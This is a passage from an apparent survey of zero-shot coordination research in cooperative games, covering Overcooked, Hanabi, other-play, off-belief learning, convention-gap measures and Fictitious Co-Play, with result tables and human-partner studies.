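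PPO_BC also behaved differently where self-play agents had failed. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agents ignored one pot, it used either pot as the situation required. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to fetch soup, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions it usually adapted to the person's route. These are again informal observations of play.

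### Unfamiliar situations as a rival explanation

A model cloned from human play has human habits, but it also behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters many more situations. Carroll and colleagues recognised that this variety alone might explain PPO_BC's advantage, in which case it would hardly matter whether the cloned model resembled people.

They thought this unlikely, partly because the joint planner, which does not learn through practice, had also done badly with the proxy. They also pointed out that population-based training should produce more robust agents than self-play, yet those agents failed in much the same way. This second argument is weak, because the population had only three agents and copies of the best kept replacing the worst, so it probably offered little variety. They did not run a more direct control, which would have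 been to train an agent with a partner as erratic as the cloned model but unlike a person.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, found that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning cope badly with unusual situations. They borrowed the idea of unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an awkward input and the correct output. Each test puts an agent in a hand-designed situation where any sensible cook would know what to do. In one, the agent has to deliver a finished soup that is standing on a counter. In another, the partner stops moving and the agent has to take over the partner's work.

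None of the trained agents scored above 65% on these tests. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% on the tests with unusual partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Starting the training games from positions that had occurred in games between people made the trained agents more robust on the tests but lowered their average reward in ordinary validation games. An agent with a higher average reward can therefore be more likely to get stuck in an unusual situation, such as when someone leaves a plate in an odd place.

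### Separating the two explanations

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated where the difficulty in Overcooked comes from. They first played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, including ones trained with human models. Even in Cramped Room, where either cook can do every job, the agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. The agent only has to keep cooking in this situation, which doesn't require a convention shared with its partner.

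Gessler and colleagues illustrate the point with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, numbered from 0. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, and both players gain 10 points if he is right or lose 10 if he is wrong. An even bulb always means a cat, so the players don't need to agree on a button in advance. But if Bob has trained with an Alice who always presses button 3, he has only seen bulbs 6 and 7. When a new Alice presses button 5 and lights bulb 10, his guess is arbitrary. The researchers trained ten such pairs separately, and the players succeeded with their own partners but failed with the others. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random had a perfect score with everyone.

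Cross-play alone would have made this look like a clash of conventions. The usual measure is the gap between how well $n$ separately trained agents play with their own copies and how well they play with each other:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i, \pi_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

A large $G$ can mean that the agents follow incompatible conventions, that each agent plays well only in situations its own copy creates, or that some training runs produced weak players.

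The original Overcooked makes the second of these problems likely. Every game starts from the same positions and nothing in the kitchen happens by chance, so two cooks could in principle get the highest possible score by each following a memorised list of moves, without responding to each other.

To see how much of the gap comes from missing experience, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen with a method they call state augmentation. Before each of ten rounds of training, they had all the agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth state. During the round, each agent played only with a copy of itself, but every game began from a randomly chosen saved state. The agents therefore practised in situations that other partners had created, but never trained with those partners. The total amount of training was the same as for ten ordinary self-play agents.

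| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other agents | Gap | Augmented: own copy | Augmented: other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

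There was no gap in two of the kitchens. In the other three, the ordinary agents' results varied widely around the average. Some pairs did as well together as with their own copies, while others delivered almost nothing. After augmentation, no pair failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states accounts for most of the gap, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for comparing methods of zero-shot coordination.

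State augmentation shrank the gap by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. In the last two kitchens, the augmented agents also scored higher with their own copies, which raised the score they had to match. If the baseline is instead what the ordinary agents scored with their own copies, state augmentation recovered between 78% and 90% of the lost points in all three kitchens.

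The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested, so each agent had practised in the situations its test partners tend to produce. All ten also drew on one shared pool of starting states, which may have made their conventions more similar even though they never trained together. That similarity could explain part of the improvement. The remaining shortfall in points after augmentation may not be due entirely to differing conventions, since ten rounds of saved states may not have covered every situation.

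The size of the original gap also varies between studies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, a paper on a newer training method, ran ordinary self-play in four of the same kitchens and found gaps of 66 points in Cramped Room, 126 in Counter Circuit, 190 in Forced Coordination and 246 in Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination, their agents scored 200 with their own copies, about the same as Gessler and colleagues' agents, but only 10 with each other, where Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 138. Details of the training can therefore make two sets of agents score very differently with new partners even when they score equally well in self-play. Kang and colleagues did not try state augmentation, so we don't know how much it would reduce these larger gaps.

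### Kitchens where partners need a signal

Gessler and colleagues then redesigned the game so that experience of more situations would not be enough. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only the area around them, and each order calls for a particular recipe from several ingredients. A display shows the recipe only to cooks standing near it. A correct delivery still earns 20 points, but a wrong one now loses 20, so a cook who alternates between two possible recipes can expect to average zero.

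The paper includes three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a larger version. In all of them, one cook knows the recipe and the other has to find it out.

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the partner at a small cost in points. A pair trained together can save this cost with a private code, for example by putting an ingredient on the middle counter.
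- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but both cooks see whether a delivery was right. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code during the game. No fixed code chosen beforehand is safe.
- In Demo Cook the cooks get neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can only start making the right soup and rely on the partner to take the hint.

Self-play agents scored between about 145 and 194 in these kitchens when paired with their own copies. They averaged below zero in four of the six kitchens when paired with each other, because penalties for wrong deliveries and other penalties outweighed the points from correct deliveries.

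| Kitchen | Self-play agents with each other | State-augmented agents with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 |

State augmentation helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the signal's meaning is clear from the action itself. A cook who puts an onion in the pot shows that the recipe contains onion. State augmentation could not help much where the signal was arbitrary, because an agent can see an onion on the middle counter many times in training and still not know what an unfamiliar partner means by it. Gessler and colleagues also tried two training methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Other-play left gaps of 96 to 193 points. Fictitious co-play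 had gaps of only 22 to 31 points in four of the six kitchens, but its agents scored poorly with everyone, averaging between 22 and 95 points even with their own copies.

These results confirm that clashing conventions can ruin cooperation even when agents have had wide experience. They do not measure how often that happens in the five original kitchens, because the new kitchens were designed to make it happen. In the original kitchens both cooks can see everything, so a mismatch usually concerns only the next few steps, and an agent that copes with surprises can look at the kitchen and replan.

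### Conventions and unfamiliarity in the original kitchens

The collisions in Coordination Ring can involve both causes. Two cooks meet head-on because their conventions differ, and they stay stuck because neither has practised stepping back. An agent used to such collisions would lose a few timesteps and carry on. This would explain why state augmentation removed the complete failures in that kitchen but still left a gap of 71 points.

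Gessler and colleagues' figures suggest that when self-play agents are paired with one another, unfamiliar situations account for nearly all of the loss in Forced Coordination and at least a large part of it in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Conventions are the most likely source of much of the remaining loss in those last two kitchens. Training in many different kitchens does not eliminate these conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that even agents trained this way differed in Counter Circuit over whether to put an onion in the nearest pot or carry it farther.

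The division could be different for human partners, because cross-play only detects differences between agents. If every self-play agent ignores the bottom pot in Asymmetric Advantages, that shared habit will cause no trouble until a person starts filling the pot. The habit may not have been a convention, though. Gessler and colleagues report that agents with a better network, trained by self-play in a version of the kitchen with limited vision, all learned to use both pots. If using both earns more, the older agents' habit was poor play rather than one of several equally workable arrangements.

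People are also slower than trained agents and make more mistakes, and practice in unusual positions does not teach an agent how long its partner will take. Agents trained with human models had learned something about how people play, but a few stray plates still made them get stuck. Gessler and colleagues tested their augmented agents only with other agents. Nobody has yet compared such agents with PPO_BC and ordinary self-play agents when all are paired with people, so we don't know how much of the shortfall with human partners comes from unfamiliar situations.

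## Hanabi: private conventions and training methods that avoid them

Hanabi gives clearer evidence about conventions than Overcooked, because players depend on their partners' hints and have to interpret them. Self-play agents often attach private meanings to hints, and a partner who reads them differently plays or discards the wrong cards. Two training methods, other-play and off-belief learning, prevent many of these private conventions from forming.

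### How self-play invents codes

Suppose that early in training an agent happens to hint yellow slightly more often when its partner's first card is safe to discard. The partner, a copy of the same agent, scores slightly better if it discards that card after a yellow hint. This makes the hint more useful, so the agent gives it more consistently, and the pair eventually develops a reliable code. Another training run starts with different chance patterns and can end with a different code. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a "blue" hint means that the partner should play the first card from the left.

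Hu and colleagues tested how well separately trained agents play Hanabi together. They trained 12 agents, three from different random starting points for each of four network designs. They used the simplified action decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Agents sometimes act at random during training to explore, which makes it harder for a partner to learn what their actions mean. SAD therefore also shows the partner which action the agent would otherwise have chosen.

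With their own copies, the SAD agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25. With each other, they averaged 2.52.

The researchers then counted how often each response followed each hint when an agent played with a copy of itself. One SAD agent used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When these two play together, the first agent can hint for its partner to discard a useless card, and the partner can instead play a card that doesn't fit, so the team loses a life.

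Gessler and colleagues traced most of the cross-play gap in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations. Such situations probably also hurt cross-play in Hanabi, since a misread hint can lead to positions that neither agent has seen. But the hint counts show directly that these agents disagreed about what the hints meant.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains an agent to do well with partners who may have made different arbitrary choices. They illustrate this with a modified lever game. Nine of the ten levers still give 1 point if both players pull the same one, but the tenth gives only 0.9.

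Suppose two players score only when they pull the same lever, and they can choose from nine identical levers that pay 1 and a single lever that pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, because that earns the most with a copy of themselves. Two strangers have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, so if each picks one at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both reason this way, they can choose the 0.9 lever because there is only one, and earn 0.9 every time.

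To apply this to other games, other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ is a way of relabelling states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. For every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of moving to the next state and $R$ the reward. The same must hold for what each player observes. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine levers worth 1 is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes the payoffs.

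Self-play looks for the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the average score of a pair trained together. Other-play relabels the partner at random:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, each equally likely. If the agent learns to pull lever three, the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine levers equally often and the pair averages 0.11. If the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever, relabelling changes nothing and the pair earns 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, other-play agents all chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with separately trained partners. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained self-play agents.

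Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer cannot score higher with any other available learning rule. The proof assumes that neither designer can use labels, so training is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy. It therefore applies to partners built for the same problem, but not to people.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the reorderings of the five colours. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate random reordering for each agent, so one agent's yellow may be the other's blue. Hints still point at the right cards, and a player who learns that three cards share a colour can use that fact. But if an agent uses a yellow hint to mean "discard your first card", its partner sees a different colour from game to game and cannot learn the code.

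Shuffling the colours in other-play training does not remove every private code. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are reordered. Codes based on rank also remain, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game and can't be swapped.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods included an auxiliary task, designed for Hanabi, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or still unknown.

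| Training method | With own copy | With each other | With each other, worst agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. The auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Other-play agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks learned a wider range of strategies and did worse together. The colour shuffle therefore still allows many incompatible strategies, and agents with larger networks seem more likely to learn them.

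### The test with twenty people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and knew nothing about how either worked. Some deals are much harder than others, so two people played each deal, one with each agent.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = 0.004).

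Under the published rules, a game that ends with a third error scores zero. With that scoring, the self-play agent would have averaged at most 3.75, even with perfect scores in its three remaining games.

This self-play agent had seemed much better at coordinating than the SAD agents that averaged 2.52. Hu and colleagues downloaded it from an earlier project and chose it for its cross-play score of 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. The other-play agent came from a group that averaged 22.07 in cross-play, only about one point more, but in a harder test that mixed network designs. A good cross-play score is not enough to show that an agent will play well with people, because agents with the same network and training method can evidently settle on similar conventions that people don't understand.

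The test has limits as evidence for other-play. It compared only two agents, which came from different training set-ups, so the relabelled partner may not explain the whole difference. Each person played only one game with each agent, which gave them little time to learn its habits. The study also measured scores, not people's ratings of the agents as teammates. Hu and colleagues mention that an agent written by hand to play well with people had earlier averaged about 15 points with them, so other-play roughly matched it, though with different people and decks.

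### Labels and focal points

Other-play ignores labels, but people often use them to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York City. Many places would work equally well if your friend chose the same one, so it makes sense to pick one that stands out to both of you. Such a choice is called a focal point, and it depends on shared associations that a list of actions and payoffs leaves out.

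If one of the nine levers worth 1 had a red arrow painted on it, two people might well both pull it and earn 1 point each. An other-play agent that receives only the payoffs would treat the marked lever like the other eight, choose the 0.9 lever, and earn nothing with a person who followed the arrow. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude labels because independent designers may not share any, but a person and an agent trained on human material may share many.

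In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice with language models, which can read the labels. In one game, players could coordinate on a lever worth 1.01, slightly more than the others, or on one marked with a big red arrow. The models wrote their strategies as program code, and the strategies often failed to match because some followed the payoff and others the arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. In another game, the models coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in order. Standard methods that cannot use this order lead players to a safer option with a lower reward.

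Labels can therefore help partners who read them the same way, but they also add another thing partners can interpret differently. The players here were language models, so the results don't show how often two people would choose the arrow.

Shuffling Hanabi's colours probably does little harm on this account, because red is not obviously a better signal for "play" than for "discard". The more serious problem is that people may already share a convention about colour hints in general. The other-play agents tended to use colour hints to tell a partner to save a card, or to begin a message that a rank hint would complete. Hu and colleagues found this easy to understand but not typical of experienced players.

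### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) restricts what an agent infers from its partner's actions. Suppose a partner points out a green card. The literal, or grounded, information is that the card is green. If the players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this". Off-belief learning starts with agents that use only the grounded information.

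At level 1, the agent interprets every past action as if a player had chosen it at random. A random player would be just as likely to point out a green card whether or not it was playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green. But it expects all future actions to come from the policy it is learning, so it can give a useful hint and count on its partner to respond sensibly to the facts the hint reveals.

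Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the agent attributes to past play and $\pi_1$ the policy it is learning. The value of a position to player $i$ is

$$V_i = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

Here $\tau^i$ is everything player $i$ has seen and done. $\Pr(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is the probability that the complete history, including hidden cards, is $\tau$, assuming everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average score from that point on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The agent gives higher probability to actions with higher value and equal probability to actions with equal value.

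In self-play, what a hint means depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on what hints mean, so training can settle on many different policies. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by using $\pi_0$ to fix the meaning of past actions in advance. Each decision then depends only on later decisions, so one can in principle find the policy by working backwards from the end of the game. Hu and colleagues prove that this policy is unique for a given $\pi_0$. Neural network training only approximates it, so results still differ slightly between runs.

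Another version of the cat-or-dog guessing game shows the effect. Bob's guess is again worth 10 points if right and −10 if wrong, but he can also decline to guess and earn 0.5 points. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point.

In self-play, some pairs learned that a lit bulb means cat and others that it means dog. Partners trained together earned 10 points, but partners trained separately earned 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest. A level-1 Bob treats the light as random, so he would decline to guess because guessing earns 0 on average. Alice therefore does better to remove the barrier so that Bob can see the animal. This reduces the reward to 5, but they earn it with any partner trained the same way.

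This would not work if the partner's future moves were also treated as random. In the older k-level approach, each level learns a best response to the level below, starting from a random player. Its level-1 Alice ends the game for 1 point, because a Bob who guesses at random would not use the open view.

When Hayler and colleagues described this game to language models, Gemini 3 Pro took a lit bulb to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Each model reasoned that its choice was the natural one.

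At level 2, the agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them. If its partner passes up an action that looks useful, the agent can infer that the partner has seen a reason not to take it. Level 3 interprets actions as if a level-2 agent had taken them, and so on. Conventions return gradually, but they follow from the level below rather than from accidents in training.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first trained a network on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's hidden hand. During training, the agent repeatedly replaces its real hand with one drawn from these predictions, simulates its action and its partner's reply, and learns from the resulting score. The researchers then tested the agents with three bots that the agents had not trained with. Rank Bot was trained with other-play and uses rank hints to signal plays. Color Bot does roughly the same with colours,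 which extra rewards encouraged early in its training. Clone Bot, the human proxy, was trained by behaviour cloning on games from an online board game platform.

| Training method | Own copy | Separately trained copies | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
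| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 points without conventions, so a pair can earn most of the points using only the literal content of hints. It knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Level 2 scored another 2.5 points, and further levels added little. With Clone Bot, level 1 scored 5 points more than other-play but only about half a point more than k-level, well within the variation between k-level runs.

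Scores with the other two bots depended heavily on the partner's convention. Other-play did very well with Rank Bot, which came from the same method, and very badly with Color Bot. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored 3 points more than level 2 with Color Bot, but 1.5 points less with Rank Bot. As the agents infer more from hints, they become better partners for players who use colour hints to request plays and somewhat worse partners for players who use rank hints.

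Scores with Clone Bot may not predict scores with people. Other-play scored 8.55 with Clone Bot and 15.75 with the board game club, but these results are hard to compare because Clone Bot games counted as zero after a third error, the two tests used different agents, and people, unlike Clone Bot, can adjust to a partner's habits. Hu and colleagues expect off-belief learning to do much better than other-play with people, but they did not test it with any.

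Off-belief learning also has weaknesses. It requires players to act in turn, and converting a game with simultaneous moves into turns doesn't always help. In the lever game, one player would pull a lever in secret, and then the other would pull one. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it picks one of the nine levers worth 1 rather than the one worth 0.9. The pair averages about 0.11, while other-play earns 0.9.

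People can also form conventions during a game, which Hu and colleagues say their method doesn't capture. Suppose a partner has twice hinted red just before a red card proved playable. A person may notice the pattern and act on it the third time. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent has to discard such a pattern if it treats past actions as random.

### Measuring conventions in play

Cross-play scores show that two partners failed to coordinate, but not how much either relied on conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this more directly. They compare how often played cards should fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, with how often they do fail:

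$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

For each of $N$ plays, $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal probability of failure, and $y_i$ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal information.

In the paper's worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card fits only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The deck has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. After subtracting the copies the player can see, eight possible cards remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of these would fit and five would not, so $\hat{p} = 5/8$. If players succeed with such cards more than 37.5% of the time, the gap is positive.

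The researchers applied this to three sets of two-player games:

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People's plays with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Two AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs were simple rule-based agents, and 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, so their gap is not typical of trained agents. Fukushima and colleagues also ran the published off-belief agents. Their gap was +1.6 points at level 1 and +12.4, +16.9, +19.9 and +21.7 points at levels 2 to 5. Agents at higher levels played riskier cards by the literal measure, with predicted failures rising from 7.8% at level 1 to 24.1% at level 5, but their actual failures fell from 6.3% to 2.4%.

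People's results with AI partners depended heavily on the partner. The data came from an earlier study that randomly assigned one of three hand-written agents to each game. Two of them, Full and Intentional, choose hints by considering what the person will do in response. The third, Outer, mainly supplies missing facts. People played cards of similar literal risk with all three, but their plays failed 14% of the time with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. These failure rates were lower than the literal risk by 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 points, respectively. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

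The contrast was sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 69% of these plays were expected to fail, but only 22% did. When people played with AI partners, 72% were expected to fail and 84% did. People may have been following a convention that their AI partner did not share, though impatience or experimentation could also explain the figures.

### What a nonzero gap proves

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal answers they produce. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank satisfies the last condition.

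So if the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap over many games shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. To check this, the researchers simulated about two million plays that met all three conditions and found a gap of −0.01 points.

A nonzero gap can arise without a shared convention, because a partner who prefers to hint playable cards also creates one. A rule-based player who responded to such hints by playing the hinted card had a gap of +15.5 points. The gap also doesn't measure how much information passed between the players or how well they played. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15% of the time, while the other two agents played almost only cards that were certain to be playable and almost never failed.

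An overall gap near zero can also hide failures. When a level-1 off-belief agent moved first in games with a level-5 partner, its gap was +0.1 points overall, but −19.5 points for cards that no hint had pointed to and slightly positive for the rest.

The comparison between human pairs and people with AI partners needs further caution. The human pairs played on a website whose community publishes and teaches Hanabi conventions, while a different group played with AI partners on a different system. Two people accounted for 53% of the plays with AI partners, although giving each person equal weight only reduces the gap to +14.6 points. The researchers also excluded unfinished games between people, and the proof does not cover this kind of selection.

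### The conventions people use and agents lack

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, looked for the conventions behind these gaps. About three-quarters of the level-5 agents' gap came from one situation, in which a player immediately plays a card that the partner has just identified by colour. By the literal measure, 41% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 1% did. The agents in effect treated a colour hint as meaning "play this card". People's gap in this situation was almost the same, at +40.9 points compared with the agents' +40.3. Without any data from human games, off-belief learning had thus produced a convention that these people also use.

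Other human conventions were almost absent from the agents' play. Players in this community use the finesse, in which one player points out a card and the partner takes this as a request to play another card. The convention fixes that other card's place in the hand. In 193 cases, people followed a colour hint to one card by immediately playing another that no hint had touched. These plays should have failed about 70% of the time, but fewer than 6% did. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express this kind of hint, because each level interprets a hint by what the level below would have meant.

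The level-5 agents still outscored the average human pair, 24.2 points to 18.5, so they did not need the finesse to play well with their own copies. But if a human partner uses the finesse, an agent that treats the hint as a request to play the hinted card may make a serious mistake. This mismatch would not arise with people who never learned the finesse, which may be true of members of a board game club.

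Fukushima and Puphal found that models cloned from human games kept the conventions people share with the agents but lost the distinctively human ones. An agent tested with such a clone instead of people could therefore score well and still misread experienced players.

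## Training with many simulated partners

Other-play and off-belief learning try to keep an agent from learning arbitrary conventions. Another approach assumes that partners will follow different conventions anyway and teaches the agent to cope with them. It replaces the agent's training copy with a partner population, which is a set of simulated partners that play in different ways. If the population consists of the policies $\hat\pi_1, \dots, \hat\pi_N$, the agent aims for

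$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J(\pi, \hat\pi_k),$$

which is a best response to the population as a whole.

Suppose a soup is worth 20 points, and 60% of partners walk clockwise round the kitchen while the rest walk anticlockwise. If the agent and its partner go in opposite directions, they clash and earn nothing. An agent that always walks clockwise averages 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. An agent that waits to see which way its partner goes, then goes the same way, loses 2 points by waiting but earns 18 with every partner.

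The agent would not learn to wait through self-play, because its copy always walks clockwise and waiting would only lower the score from 20 to 18. It also would not learn to wait from a population in which more than 90% of partners walk clockwise, because always walking clockwise would average more than 18. The population therefore has to include the behaviour that the agent will meet in people, often enough that adapting raises the agent's average score. The agent must also be able to base its actions on what its partner has done so far, so researchers often give it a network with memory.

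### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which many later methods build on. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random starting point of their networks, so they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent as it was before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with very different levels of skill, at no extra training cost.
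3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent has to adjust to its partners because their policies are frozen. The method is named after fictitious play, which also uses past versions of a policy, but here those versions stand in for less skilled partners.

Strouse and colleagues tested how much the saved versions, called checkpoints, contribute. They also varied the design of the partners' networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens when the agents played with three kinds of partner they had not trained with.

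| Training population | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Without earlier checkpoints | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| With varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| With varied networks, without earlier checkpoints | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints more than halved deliveries with the human proxy. Varying the networks recovered some of those deliveries but gave no improvement when the checkpoints were included.

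Gessler and colleagues found that self-play agents in Overcooked fail largely because they meet unfamiliar situations. A half-trained partner creates such situations when it stands in the way, leaves things in odd places or stops working, so an agent that trains with one has to learn to carry on regardless. Much of the benefit of Fictitious Co-Play came from these unskilled partners, so its success is not clear evidence that a variety of conventions is what helps.

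### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. They compared Fictitious Co-Play with three alternatives: self-play; population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs; and an agent trained, like PPO_BC, with a partner cloned from human games. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Everyone played with all the types of agent, so a few skilled people could not raise one type's results as easily as in Carroll and colleagues' study.

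Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison), and did at least as well in every kitchen. Removing the earlier checkpoints again lowered the score (p < .001). People also preferred this agent to all the others (p < .05 for each comparison). They preferred the agent trained with a cloned partner to the one from population play (p = .003), even though the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

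The agent's behaviour suggests why people liked it. In kitchens with two pots, it used its most-used pot about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people, while the other agents relied heavily on one pot. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which Strouse and colleagues take as a sign that it got stuck less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others stood still until the participant gave way.

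The comparison with human data is less secure because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between the training model and the human proxy. Fictitious Co-Play therefore beat an agent whose human model was trained on roughly a third as much play as the one in Carroll and colleagues' study.

Population play did worse even though it also trained 32 agents. Agents that learn together in a common-payoff game drift towards the same way of playing, because each one gains by adopting whatever already works with the others. Each agent also has less reason to adapt to its partners, because they keep adapting to it. And because they all improve together, none of them meets a beginner late in training. In Fictitious Co-Play, the partners instead train separately, stay frozen and include beginners. The ablations measure only the effect of the beginners, so we can't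 tell how much the other differences contribute.

### Populations that reward variety

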